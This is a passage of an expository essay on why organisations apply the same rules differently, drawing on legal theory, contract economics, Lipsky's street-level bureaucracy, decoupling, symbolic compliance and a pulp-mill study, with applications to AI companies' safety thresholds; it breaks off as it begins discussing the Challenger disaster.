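Julia Black, a British legal scholar who studied financial regulators, argued in *Rules and Regulators* (1997) that a rule's certainty depends on its readers as well as its wording. If regulators and firms belong to one "interpretive community", with shared training and a shared understanding of the rule's purpose, they can predict how others will apply even a vague phrase. For example, most people don't know the word "replevin", but lawyers understand it to mean an action to recover wrongly taken goods.

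Before teams from the American League and the National League regularly played each other, Schauer recounts, baseball umpires in both leagues worked from the same written definition of a strike but called strikes differently. Each league's practice still bound its umpires, and an American League umpire who adopted the National League's strike zone would have faced criticism or punishment. A pitcher could learn what to expect within either league, though reading the rule book would not have revealed the difference.

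Black's reply explains well how vague rules can work, but it does not guarantee that two organisations will apply them alike. Bix credits the literary theorist Stanley Fish with describing how the answer to a question can seem obvious within one group while other groups answer it differently. Members of each group may not notice that they are interpreting. To decide alike, organisations need to belong to a common community, formed for example through shared training or a common body of past decisions. This matters for AI companies whose capability thresholds use similar but ambiguous words.

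### Incomplete contracts

Economists reached a similar problem through business contracts. A thirty-year contract between a power station and a coal mine can't list every possible change in prices, technology or pollution law. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (not the legal philosopher) based a theory of ownership on such gaps in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986). When a contract does not cover some use of an asset, the owner decides. They called this power "residual rights of control".

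Who has the right to decide what a contract leaves open affects what people do long before any gap appears. Suppose the power station could spend 30 on a boiler suited to this mine's coal, which would create a gain of 50. The gain depends on a grade of coal that the two sides could not describe in the contract. If the mine is independent, its owner can demand a share of the gain once the boiler is in place. An equal split would leave the power station with 25 after spending 30. Foreseeing this, it doesn't buy the boiler, and the two sides together lose a net benefit of 20. If the power station owned the mine, it could order the coal itself, keep the whole 50 and invest. But the mine's manager would then have less reason to work on improvements, because the power station could take the benefit. Grossman and Hart concluded that control should go to the side whose investment matters more.

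Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole objected in 1999 that parties who can foresee what outcomes would be worth to them can sometimes write a contract that works almost as well as a complete one, even if they can't describe those outcomes beforehand. The objection is weaker when people can't foresee what outcomes would be worth either, the situation H. L. A. Hart had in mind with the toy car.

The economic theory focuses on who has the power to decide cases the text does not settle, rather than on what the text means. Two organisations with identical rules may give that power to different people, such as a safety officer in one and a head of sales in the other. Anyone comparing them would want to know who holds it, as well as how the rules are worded.

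Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, applied the theory to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019). Designers often train a system by giving it a reward function, a formula that scores its behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat this formula as an incomplete contract, because designers can't specify the right score for every action in every situation. In their example, a robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. Someone puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because the formula doesn't mention vases. A human worker whose contract also didn't mention vases would walk around it, because people fill gaps in their instructions from law, custom and a sense of what the employer would obviously want.

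They proposed building systems that could find and apply these unstated terms, since longer formulas would always leave something out. Language models have since learned a great deal about human customs from text, enough to predict that a user doesn't want a broken vase. But a system may still not act on a custom it has learned, and customs can conflict. If walking around the vase made an urgent delivery late, the system would have to weigh one unstated term against another, much as a human official would.

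### Room to differ

Organisations may make the same choice even when a text leaves them room to differ. No judge would sentence a jaywalker to death, and the realists whom Arulanantham describes can agree that this is certain. They would attribute it to moral and political attitudes that judges share, with or without a clear rule. Similarly, two park authorities might both admit the toy car because both employ parents of small children.

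The two drug regulators, the FDA and the EMA, disagreed far more often over early support than over final approvals, though in both kinds of decision officials apply general words that leave room for judgment. Open texture helps explain how the agencies could disagree at all, but not why they disagreed more over early support or why the EMA was stricter on cancer drugs. Explaining those differences requires looking at the people who apply the words and the conditions they work in, which is where scholars of public administration begin.

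## The view that workload and incentives decide how discretion is used

Housing inspectors in Boston could once drop a complaint after three visits at which nobody was home. In *Rationing Services*, Michael Lipsky describes how inspectors became good at telephoning when people were likely to be out, or arrived late for appointments, which made it more likely that they would find nobody home. The number of visits was unambiguous and the inspectors understood the rule, but some of them used it to reduce their workload.

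Two groups of scholars argue that how officials use discretion depends on their situation. Lipsky, an American political scientist, and others in public administration emphasise officials' heavy workloads and lack of time, while economists emphasise what officials know and what they stand to gain.

### Too many cases, unclear goals and captive clients

The Boston story appears in Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the best-known book on front-line officials. These officials are police officers, teachers, social workers, lower-court judges and other public employees who deal with citizens face to face and have a good deal of independence in how they do it. *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1969) had already set out the conditions that make their work difficult.

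Front-line workers have too many cases. A police officer who breaks up a bar fight may not have time to find out who started it, and so arrests both people. Hiring more staff may help only temporarily, because a free service attracts new users when it improves. Lipsky cites a survey in Detroit in which barely 1% of residents said they needed a lawyer for a family matter, although about 40% of legal aid clients had first come for help with one. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because one is a share of residents and the other a share of clients, but it is plausible that people ask for help more often once someone seems ready to give it.

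Their goals are also vague and conflicting. Judges are supposed to hear each case on its merits and to clear the backlog. The public expects police officers to treat everyone alike, while some residents want them to "clean up" particular parts of town. Lipsky thinks such goals stay vague because society is unwilling to give any of them up.

Finally, their clients can't go elsewhere. Pupils and defendants didn't choose to come, and a welfare claimant usually has no other office to try. A restaurant that kept people waiting four hours would soon lose its customers, but an agency with more applicants than it can handle loses nothing when some give up.

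Suppose a rule requires housing inspectors to investigate every complaint, a proper investigation takes two hours, and each inspector works 30 hours a week. An inspector who gets 15 complaints a week can obey the rule, but one who gets 30 has to spend one hour on each, drop half of them or find a way to make fewer people complain. Two offices with the same rule and equally conscientious staff will therefore treat similar complaints differently if one serves a town with worse housing and so gets more complaints per inspector.

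### Rationing, sorting and routine

Officials ration a free service by making it slow and troublesome to get. One New York welfare office shut its doors at noon because its staff could not process any more applicants that day for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. In 1976 the city introduced administrative controls on welfare. Acceptance rates for new applicants reportedly fell by half, and the city ended 18,000 cases a month. Half of the people it cut off had failed to attend a review, answer a posted questionnaire or verify school attendance. Lipsky concluded that they had lost their benefits because of the trouble of staying on the rolls.

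Managers often do this knowingly. In 1969 the city's budget bureau proposed closing seven welfare outreach centres, partly because this would lengthen the wait for a decision from two weeks to a month. The bureau also hoped the inconvenience would deter some marginally eligible people.

Officials also sort people. Public defenders, who represent defendants too poor to hire a lawyer, can't take every case to trial, so they fight a few and settle the others as well as they can. Police officers often go by a person's manner, which is much quicker to assess than the facts of a case. They tend to be lenient with offenders who seem sorry and harsh with those who seem disrespectful, and they sometimes test suspects to see which attitude they show.

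Routines also save time, and they can affect legal outcomes. Lower courts typically summon fifty to a hundred defendants for the same hour, then make them wait, sometimes for most of the day, while the judge deals with more urgent matters. After waiting that long, a defendant may decide that contesting a minor charge isn't worth the trouble, so the timetable discourages not-guilty pleas even though no rule does.

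Lipsky's central claim is that these habits become the organisation's policy, whatever its documents say. Officials find it painful to fall short of their ideals every day, so they adopt a narrower idea of the job that they can live up to. One judge concentrates on punishment and another on rehabilitation. A police officer who thinks the job is mainly to keep the peace may ignore a minor offence, while one who thinks it is to enforce the law would make an arrest. Zacka, a political theorist, likewise describes front-line workers who settle, often unknowingly, for one reduced view of their responsibilities. Some agencies then recruit people who share the prevailing view, so few colleagues are left to challenge it.

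For this reason, Lipsky doubted that better-educated recruits would change much. He quotes the sociologist Eliot Freidson, who reviewed studies of doctors and found that their immediate working environment explained some important parts of their performance much better than their training did.

Drug treatment centres made different decisions once they had to compete for clients. When there were few centres, they could insist that clients live on the premises. In the early 1970s, new funding created more centres just as the number of drug users began to fall. The centres began to accept people they would earlier have judged too difficult to help, and counted a bed as occupied even if the client wasn't there full time.

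Lipsky collected such examples from studies of individual agencies, mostly in American cities in the 1960s and 1970s. They are good evidence that officials cope in these ways. But few of the studies compared offices that were alike in everything except workload, so the examples don't show how much of the difference between two offices comes from workload.

### Judging people

For *Cops, Teachers, Counselors* (2003), Maynard-Moody and Musheno collected stories between 1996 and 1999 from 48 police officers, middle-school teachers and counsellors who help disabled people find work. According to the data record, *Justice in the Delivery of Government Services*, each participant prepared two or three stories about times when a sense of fairness or unfairness had affected a decision. The participants explained their decisions mainly by their moral judgments of the people they dealt with, and less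 by law or policy.

If that is how officials decide, a lighter caseload won't make their decisions uniform. A counsellor with plenty of time would still do more for a client who seemed deserving, and two offices whose staff disagreed about who deserves help would produce different results from the same rule. In their new edition, Maynard-Moody and Musheno add that officials also draw on professional and field learning. Slee, in *Of the State, against the State*, similarly found in fieldwork with public defenders that their professional knowledge and position in the court shaped how they used their discretion.

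One objection is that all this evidence comes from officials' own accounts. Officials who are asked for stories about fairness will leave out the hundred forms they processed by the book that week. They may also misremember their reasons. An officer who let a driver off because the shift was nearly over may later recall doing it because the driver was polite. The participants also weren't a random sample.

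Maynard-Moody and Musheno, in *‘Playing the rules’* (2015), accept part of this view. They write that they had challenged "the singularity, but not the importance" of seeing officials as people who implement policy. The stories they collected are better evidence of how officials justify their use of discretion than of how often a moral judgment changes the outcome.

### Formal and real authority

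Most front-line officials have a superior who could overrule them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision, to explain why superiors often don't overrule them.

"Formal and Real Authority in Organizations", by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997), models a subordinate who investigates several possible projects and recommends one to a superior, who can also investigate. If the superior learns enough, they pick the project that suits the organisation best. Otherwise they accept the recommendation, because choosing without information might be disastrous and the two people's interests overlap at least partly. The subordinate then has real authority, meaning effective control over the decision, even though the formal right to decide belongs to the superior.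 The subordinate may have recommended the project because it is easier to carry out or leads to a better job.

Let *E* be the probability that the superior learns enough to choose, and *e* the probability that the subordinate does. The subordinate decides in fact with probability

(1 − *E*) × *e*.

Suppose a superior with two inspectors learns enough to judge 80% of the enforcement plans they propose, and the inspectors investigate properly half the time. The inspectors decide when they have investigated properly and the superior knows too little to judge their plan, which happens in 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of cases. Another superior has ten inspectors and learns enough to judge only 20% of their plans. These inspectors expect to get their way, so they have more reason to investigate, and do so properly 90% of the time. They decide in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases. Both superiors have the same right to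 overrule, but outcomes in the second office will mostly reflect what the inspectors want.

Urgency also makes it harder to reject other people's work. Company directors who first see the annual report when it is finished usually have to approve it, as do outside examiners who wait for the finished thesis. An executive who receives a long risk assessment the night before an AI model's launch is in much the same position. Subordinates may also withhold information if they think a superior would use it to overrule them, so the superior may know less the more their interests differ.

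This weakens Davis's remedy of having a second person check each decision, because a reviewer who knows much less than the official will mostly confirm what the official has done. Aghion and Tirole also see a drawback in more checking, because a subordinate whose superior is likely to decide anyway has less reason to find out which choice is best. They argue that some overload can even be useful, because subordinates have more reason to take the initiative when their superior is too busy to interfere.

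### Rewards for what is easy to measure

Lipsky noticed that public managers who must choose between serving more people and serving them well usually face pressure to serve more, partly because quality is hard to demonstrate. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) analysed what happens when an employer pays for the part of a job that is easy to measure.

Paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores gives teachers a reason to work harder, but also a reason to spend less time on anything the test leaves out, such as curiosity or clear speech. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating.

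Suppose a homeowner hires a builder and wants the work done carefully and on time, but can measure only punctuality. The job is worthless if the builder takes no care. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract then pays a fixed wage with no bonus for punctuality, even though one would be easy to write. The proof assumes that the builder will willingly do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed wage, and that every hour spent on speed is an hour taken from care. Where doing one task makes the other easier, a bonus for the measurable task can improve both.

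The same logic applies to a safety reviewer whose employer pays for speed. Suppose the reviewer works 40 hours a week and always has files waiting. Each file takes an hour to process. One in 50 contains a hidden hazard, which a second hour of checking would reveal. The reviewer earns a bonus of *w* per file and pays a penalty of 1,000 for each missed hazard traced back to them. Each missed hazard has probability *q* of being traced.

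A careful reviewer finishes 20 files a week and misses nothing. A hasty one finishes 40 and misses 40/50 = 0.8 hazards on average. Haste therefore earns an extra 20*w* in bonuses and costs 800*q* in expected penalties, so it pays when

20*w* > 800*q*, or *w* > 40*q*.

If people trace one missed hazard in ten, a reviewer gains more by rushing than by taking care whenever the bonus per file is above 4. An organisation that pays 3 per file will get careful reviews, and one that pays 10 will get hasty ones, although both have told their reviewers to approve only safe products. To get careful reviews, the second organisation could cut its bonus below 4 or trace more than a quarter of missed hazards. Reminding reviewers that safety comes first would change neither the bonus nor the share of missed hazards that are traced.

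As a further remedy, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the measurable tasks to one person and the others to someone else. A clerk could process files for a bonus while a colleague on a fixed salary looks for hazards. This works only if the tasks can be separated and the clerk can't send files out before the colleague has finished.

### Capture and careers

Officials may also respond to rewards from outside their organisation. Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. The economist George Stigler developed the idea in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Suppose strict enforcement of a pollution rule would cost five companies 10 million dollars each and benefit 50 million residents by 2 dollars each. The residents would gain twice what the companies would lose, but hardly anyone would campaign for 2 dollars, while each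 company would have good reason to hire lobbyists.

Stigler was mainly interested in how industries obtain favourable rules, but capture can also affect how officials enforce them. Inspectors may see the companies every week but rarely see the residents. They may rely on the companies for data, and some hope to work for them one day. If an agency knows only what a company has told it, the agency has formal authority, in Aghion and Tirole's terms, but the company has much of the real authority.

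Capture could explain why one agency is consistently more lenient than another that applies the same rule, as with the state and federal bank supervisors mentioned earlier, if the more lenient agency is closer to the industry. But leniency alone is poor evidence of capture. An environmental agency, for example, may be lenient because it has too few inspectors, or because the law requires it to protect jobs as well as rivers. A shortage of inspectors should lead to milder treatment for all companies, whereas capture should mainly benefit those with influence. This difference is an imperfect test, because overworked officials may also avoid companies with good lawyers.

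Career concerns can push officials in either direction. Bengt Holmström, who co-developed the multitask model, had earlier studied managers who work hard without a bonus because good results persuade future employers of their ability. For an official, the effect depends largely on who notices the results. If a drug regulator approves a harmful drug, its victims may appear in the newspapers, but if the regulator delays a good drug, the patients who would have benefited may never find out.

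In the earlier release example, a company that rated the harm from a disaster at 100 and from an unnecessary delay at 20 held back models with a risk above 20%. If the employee who decides would personally suffer 100 from a disaster but only 2 from an unnecessary delay, the same formula gives that employee a threshold of 2%. An employee who expected a promotion for launching on time might have a threshold far above 20%. The prospect of a job in industry doesn't always make regulators lenient, since companies may also want to hire people known for understanding the rules and enforcing them strictly.

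### When conditions change

Lipsky and the economists agree that the same rule can produce different results when the people applying it face a different situation, but they disagree about motives. Most of Lipsky's officials started out wanting to help, but take shortcuts because they can't do the work properly. The people in the economic models do whatever best serves their own interests, although Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker willingly does some work without a bonus.

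The two sides therefore expect different things from extra resources. On Lipsky's account, more staff should let officials look at each case more closely, but new clients may soon use up the extra time, and officials may keep old habits they have come to believe in. More staff would barely change how the reviewer with a bonus of 10 per file works, because that reviewer would keep rushing until the queue was empty. Extra supervisors, however, should shift real authority upwards.

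On either account, closer monitoring may not improve conduct. Boston's three-visit requirement was meant to make inspectors more responsive, but they found a way to meet it without seeing anyone. Aghion and Tirole argue that more checking improves conduct when everyone knows beforehand what counts as misconduct, as with tax evasion. But when a subordinate's job is to find the best course of action, more checking can reduce the effort they put into finding it. So monitoring should work better for enforcing a speed limit than for dealing with a novel risk.

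The economists expect changes in reward to affect behaviour quickly, and to do harm if the reward covers only part of the job. Lipsky also thought incentives could change behaviour, but paying overloaded officials to close more cases would presumably lead to more rationing. A field trial among procurement officers in Punjab, Pakistan, later compared performance pay with greater authority.

Most offices have both kinds of pressure to some degree, but the two accounts are easiest to tell apart where only one is present. Lipsky would expect officials with fixed salaries and an impossible caseload to take shortcuts, even though nobody gains money from them. An economist would expect officials with plenty of time to refuse more claims if they received a bonus for each refusal, and overload couldn't explain the increase.

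Workload and incentives don't easily explain why two offices with similar caseloads, pay and supervision would settle into different habits. Lipsky's observation that agencies recruit like-minded people is part of an answer. Organisational sociologists go further and argue that each organisation works out for itself what a rule requires.

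## The view that each organisation makes its own meaning for a rule

According to many organisational sociologists, people learn at work which rules their colleagues take seriously and what counts as obeying them. Newcomers can't learn this from the rule book, so they learn it by watching who gets into trouble.

### Smoking and safety in a gypsum plant

The American sociologist Alvin Gouldner studied a gypsum plant near the Great Lakes between 1948 and 1951 and reported the results in *Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy* (1954). Chriss (2001), in *Alvin W. Gouldner and Industrial Sociology at Columbia University*, recounts that Gouldner and his assistant saw workers smoking despite no-smoking signs in various parts of the plant. The workers explained that the rule was a "dead letter". Fire insurers had put up the signs, and company policy had little to do with them. Managers warned workers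 when a fire inspector was coming, and people stopped smoking for the visit.

The same workers and managers took the safety rules seriously. These rules were more numerous and complex than those on other subjects, and every injury that needed first aid had to be reported to a safety engineer. Workers cared about their well-being, and managers thought a safe workforce was more productive. If workers felt that managers were neglecting safety, they asked for more rules, for example by trying to get safety duties written into the union contract.

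Gouldner used the term "mock bureaucracy" for cases where everyone ignores the rule, as with smoking, and "representative bureaucracy" for cases where managers and workers both support it, as with safety. In a "punishment-centred bureaucracy", one side imposes the rule on the other and punishes those who break it. His example was a rule against absenteeism, which managers could never impose on the underground miners. Burawoy (1982) writes in *The Written and the Repressed in Gouldner's Industrial Sociology* that Gouldner thought the miners resisted successfully because they were loyal to one another and believed that such dangerous work justified it.

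The wording of the rules doesn't explain these differences, since a ban on smoking is about as clear as a rule can be. An economist could explain them by incentives rather than shared meanings. Nobody inside the plant gained from the smoking ban, while both sides gained from fewer injuries. This explanation is simpler, and Gouldner's evidence on these two rules can't exclude it.

A change of manager provides a better test, because the organisation changed while many of the rules stayed the same. The old manager had tolerated lateness, long lunches and the "borrowing" of tools. After he died in 1948, his successor, whom Gouldner called Vincent Peele, began to enforce long-standing rules and added new ones. Gouldner concluded that a new manager tends to make an organisation more bureaucratic. Burawoy doubts this, because the plant had changed managers six times in 24 years and only the last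 change had threatened the easy-going regime. The company had also begun to install new machinery worth 1.5 million dollars shortly before the old manager died, competition had increased after the war, and unemployment had weakened the workers' position. The old manager might have become strict too. The five earlier changes make this objection hard to answer, and it suggests that an organisation's customs may last only while its economic circumstances allow them.

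### Decoupling

The no-smoking signs satisfied the insurers but changed little about the working day. Sociologists call this kind of gap between an organisation's formal structures and its daily work "decoupling". *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) gives the classic explanation. It argues that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because society expects them to, and that doing so brings them legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival.

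Outsiders often can't judge an organisation's work directly. Parents find it hard to measure how well a school teaches, so they look for qualified teachers and an approved curriculum. Meyer and Rowan called the beliefs behind such expectations "myths", meaning that people accept them without checking, though they may be true. An organisation without the expected features looks negligent, so a company needs no-smoking signs whether or not anyone enforces the ban. It may commission economic forecasts that nobody reads, because if a plan fails, the managers can show that they decided prudently.

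These structures can interfere with the work, and different outsiders may want incompatible things. An organisation can satisfy the outsiders and still get its work done by keeping the structure and the work apart, which is called decoupling. This requires people not to look too closely, so what Meyer and Rowan call "a logic of confidence and good faith" replaces inspection. Decoupling is harder for a car maker than for a school, because buyers can inspect a car.

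Suppose two AI companies each set up a safety committee because investors expect one. One committee meets before each launch and can delay it, while the other meets afterwards to write a report. The two committees would look the same on an organisation chart. The second company's staff may have sincerely meant the committee to meet before launches but never found the time.

Decoupling can also end. *How Institutions Form*, a later rereading of Gouldner's study, treats the coupling of rules to work as something people do, which can therefore change. Under Peele, rules that had existed mainly on paper began to govern daily work. A neglected safety policy is still different from no policy, because a new manager, a regulator or a court can start to insist on it.

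### Symbolic compliance

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that structures like these can eventually change the law itself. Her main example was the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* explains that the Act did not clearly define "discrimination", so employers had to work out what the word meant and how to measure their compliance. Edelman thought organisations had most influence over a law's meaning when it was ambiguous, regulated procedures more than results, and was weakly enforced.

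It is easier for an employer to write a policy, open an equal opportunity office and set up a grievance procedure than to prove that hundreds of promotion decisions were free of bias. Personnel managers and employment lawyers recommend these measures to one another, and soon an employer without them looks careless. Compliance is symbolic if the measures signal obedience without changing how the employer treats people. Edelman argued that an equal opportunity office can signal compliance equally well whether or not it changes anything, though she did not think that all such offices were ineffective.

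The people who run these procedures then give the law its practical meaning. In a study published in 1993, Edelman and two colleagues interviewed staff who handled discrimination complaints and found that the staff tended to treat them as ordinary management problems. For example, a woman who says her supervisor never promotes women might be offered help in getting on better with the supervisor. That may improve her working life, but nobody has decided whether the supervisor broke the law.

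When a worker sues, the judge, who never saw the workplace, can see that a grievance procedure exists but can't easily tell how well it works. If the judge treats its existence as evidence of fair treatment, lawyers will advise other employers to adopt the same procedure. Employers' own idea of compliance then becomes part of the law that is supposed to constrain them. In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) calls this the "endogeneity" of law. The resulting shared reading of the law resembles that of one of Black's interpretive communities, except that employers have had far more say in it than workers.

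Edelman tested different steps of this argument with different data. In a 1992 article, she used a survey of 346 American organisations to model how equal opportunity offices and rules spread after the Act. The results show that employers responded to the law, but not whether they discriminated less. To study the courts, Edelman and four colleagues analysed 1,024 federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges became more likely over time to infer fair treatment from such structures without adequately examining whether they worked. Judges did this most when the plaintiff had little power and when the case depended on something hard to observe directly.

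Under a Supreme Court doctrine from 1998, an employer's liability for harassment can depend on its procedures. If a supervisor harasses a worker but doesn't dismiss, demote or otherwise formally penalise them, the employer can escape liability by proving that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the worker unreasonably failed to use its procedures or otherwise avoid harm. In principle, a procedure that exists only on paper should fail this test, but Edelman worried that judges would not look closely enough to notice.

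The court opinions support the last step of the theory better than they support its implication that the structures achieved little. The opinions don't show which procedures were effective, and a judge who defers to an effective one has made no mistake. In 2006, Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly reported results from 708 American workplaces over three decades. Diversity training did little to increase the share of women and Black men in management, while making a person or committee responsible for progress did more. So some of these structures did change conduct, but a court or regulator that only checks whether an employer has a programme would give training and assigned responsibility the same credit.

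### Fourteen pulp mills

Few studies of organisations under similar rules have good measures of both attitudes and results. Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton (2003), in *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance*, collected both for 14 pulp mills: four in British Columbia, four in Washington state, three in Georgia, two in New Zealand and one in Australia. Pulp mills can pollute rivers and coastal waters badly, so governments regulate them closely and the mills must keep detailed records. The researchers chose mills with the same main production technology so that differences in pollution would not simply reflect different machinery.

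They visited the mills and interviewed environmental managers at each one, and in most cases also spoke to mill managers, head offices, regulators or local activists. They did about 70 interviews in all, according to a companion paper, *Social Licence and Environmental Protection* (Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton, 2002). They also gathered pollution figures for 1998 and 1999. For 12 mills they had the two standard measures of water quality, which are suspended solids and biological oxygen demand, an indicator of how much organic waste is in the water. For nine they had a measure of chlorinated compounds, used as a proxy for dioxins, and for the seven American mills they had records of chemical spills.

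Regulation had done much to reduce pollution. Between 1990 and 1999 the 22 pulp mills in British Columbia cut their oxygen demand per ton of pulp by 91%, their suspended solids by 50% and their chlorinated compounds by 83%, and the gap between the cleanest and dirtiest mills narrowed considerably. The largest gains came from expensive equipment, which companies often installed because a new rule was in force or coming. Rules also reassured companies that their competitors would have to spend the same money.

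By the late 1990s the mills generally complied with their permits, usually by a wide margin. At the nine mills where the researchers could compare discharges with permit limits, the oxygen demand discharged averaged 38% of what the permits allowed. But discharges still differed a lot between mills. The three cleanest averaged 1,088 kilograms of oxygen demand a day and the three dirtiest averaged 4,769. Larger mills were no dirtier than smaller ones.

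Kagan and colleagues found that American mills were as likely to be in the worse half of the sample as in the better half, although American regulators have a reputation for stricter enforcement and heavier penalties than those in the other three countries. They found no statistically significant differences between jurisdictions in oxygen demand or chlorinated compounds. The only significant difference in suspended solids was between British Columbia and New Zealand.

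This is weaker evidence against the importance of regulation than it seems. The four British Columbia mills averaged about 1,700 kilograms of oxygen demand a day, and the other eight about 3,200. With so few mills and so much variation among them, even a gap that large could easily be due to chance, so the test would probably have missed many real effects. The researchers think some of the gap was real. British Columbia did not require coastal mills to install a second stage of water treatment until the 1990s, about twenty years after the United States, so its mills had newer equipment.

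#### Management style

The researchers thought that what they called environmental management style was a better explanation, and they described five types. "Laggards" obey only to avoid costly enforcement, and no mill in the sample was one. "Reluctant compliers" aim for the legal minimum and tolerate an occasional breach. "Committed compliers" take their legal duties seriously but rarely look beyond them. "Environmental strategists" do more than the law requires because they think it is good for business in the long run, and "true believers" do so partly because they think it is right.

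| Management style | Mills with water data | Oxygen demand (kg/day) | Suspended solids (kg/day) | Spills per year (US mills only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True believers | 3 | 1,288 | 4,510 | 0 |
| Environmental strategists | 4 | 2,304 | 3,439 | 1.5 |
| Committed compliers | 4 | 3,607 | 6,155 | 3.5 |
| Reluctant complier | 1 | 4,726 | 7,212 | 3 |

The correlation between management style and oxygen demand was 0.76. For the other two pollutants, the correlations were between 0.55 and 0.66 (the article's main text and a footnote differ on which pollutant had which correlation). Part of the pattern is due to better equipment, which the keener managers had invested in. The interviews suggested that day-to-day attention, such as looking for measures that would reduce both pollution and costs, also mattered.

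The reported correlation of 0.76 is very imprecise because it comes from only 12 mills. By the usual approximation, it is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about 0.3 and 0.9. The bottom row of the table covers a single mill, whose water figures are estimates because part of the site used an older and dirtier process. Some mills also depart from the pattern. One of the true believers, in New Zealand, had the second-highest figure for suspended solids, and a committed complier in British Columbia had the second-lowest oxygen demand.

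The researchers may also have judged managers' attitudes partly by how clean their mills were. People who know that a mill is clean may interpret whatever its manager says as a sign of commitment. To guard against this, Kagan and colleagues classified the mills before analysing the pollution data, some of which they had not yet obtained, and each of the three researchers coded the interviews separately. But they had deliberately included three mills with excellent reputations and two with average or poor ones, and they inferred attitudes from managers' accounts of what they had done about pollution. So they must have had some idea of which mills were clean. In a stronger test, people who knew nothing of the mills' reputations would have classified them, and the researchers would then have tracked the mills' pollution over the next few years.

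Even a perfect measure of style might partly reflect money. Mills whose parent companies had higher profit margins in the early 1990s tended to have more ambitious managers at the end of the decade, as well as better equipment. But two of the true believers had struggled financially throughout the 1990s and still had good or excellent results.

#### Neighbours and costs

Managers often told the researchers that they needed a "social licence" as well as a legal one, meaning that local people and campaigners had to put up with the mill. One manager said, "We have to continuously convince the public we have a right to exist."

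For example, two mills in Washington state answered to the same agencies under the same laws, but one discharged nearly four times as much oxygen-depleting waste as the other. The cleaner mill stood on a city waterfront, in view of downtown offices, and its environmental manager met campaign groups two or three times a month. When a pipe burst and left white foam floating in the bay, the mill shut down and contacted the community as well as the regulators. The dirtier mill was the main employer in a small, remote town, and campaigners seldom contacted it. Its parent company was larger and had more money than the cleaner mill's, so a lack of money is unlikely to explain the difference.

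Social pressure did not always work. Greenpeace campaigned against a mill in New Zealand, whose managers went to court to restrain individual campaigners and ran their own publicity campaign. That mill had the worst figures in the sample for both oxygen demand and suspended solids. Even the waterfront mill became open with its neighbours only after new owners took over. Gunningham and colleagues could not quantify social pressure, so their study does not show how much it mattered compared with management style. The two are also hard to separate, because years of dealing with angry neighbours may change a manager's attitudes.

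Costs limited what even the most eager managers could do. One mill in British Columbia spent a billion dollars on new facilities and began making pulp without chlorine. The paper was cream-coloured and more expensive, and not enough customers wanted it. Mounting losses forced the mill to use some chlorine again. No other mill in the sample followed it in eliminating chlorine.

The mills differed mostly in how far they went beyond their legal obligations, so the study is better evidence about how organisations use the freedom a rule leaves them than about how they interpret its words. Their legal obligations also differed, and reputation affected those of the two Washington mills. The state gave the cleaner mill 18 months to submit a report on controlling dioxins, but required the dirtier one to submit a preliminary report within six months and get its plans approved at each stage.

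### Unwritten understandings

Organisations often fail when they try to copy a rule that works well for a competitor. The economists Robert Gibbons and Rebecca Henderson asked why in *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities* (2012). One of their examples is Toyota, where assembly workers who notice a problem can pull a cord that may stop the production line. Any car maker can install a cord, but its workers also need to know which problems justify pulling it and to trust that nobody will punish them for a false alarm.

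Gibbons and Henderson call this kind of unwritten understanding a relational contract. No court will enforce it, so it lasts only if both sides value their future cooperation more than what they could gain by breaking it. Suppose a manager gets *C* in each period by honouring the understanding. By breaking it, the manager gets a larger amount *D* once, but only *P* in every later period, because workers stop reporting problems. The one-off gain is *D* − *C*, and the loss in each later period is *C* − *P*. If the manager discounts the future at a rate of *r* per period, that stream of losses is worth (*C* − *P*)/*r* today, so the manager will keep the understanding when

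*D* − *C* < (*C* − *P*) / *r*.

For example, let *C* be 10, *D* be 25 and *P* be 7. A manager who punishes a worker for stopping the line on a busy day gains 15 at once and loses 3 in each later period. A manager with a discount rate of 10% values that loss at 3/0.1 = 30, which is more than the gain, and leaves the worker alone. A manager who expects to change jobs soon might have a discount rate of 25%, value the loss at 3/0.25 = 12, and punish the worker. The two managers' factories may have the same written rule that anyone can stop the line.

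This is the problem of credibility, and a manager might solve it quickly, for example by publicly thanking someone who stopped the line for no good reason. Gibbons and Henderson think that clarity usually takes longer. If a worker stops the line over a faulty gauge and is moved to another job the next week, the manager may have meant the move as training, but colleagues may see it as punishment and not pull the cord themselves. People learn what a promise covers by going through many such cases together. A competitor can copy the cord and the rule in a week, but not the years of shared cases, and hiring a few of Toyota's managers would bring in only the managers' side of the understanding.

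The theory explains why workers in two companies may react differently to the same promise. It is hard to test, because nobody can observe *C*, *D* and *P* directly, and a researcher can always find values that fit what happened. The theory also doesn't assume that the understanding is a good one, since staff can learn just as reliably that nobody welcomes bad news or that some damage is nothing to worry about.

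### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets that rubber rings were meant to seal. Engineers at NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had known for years that the gas sometimes damaged these rings. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan spent about a decade studying why the shuttle kept flying despite this damage, and published her answer in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

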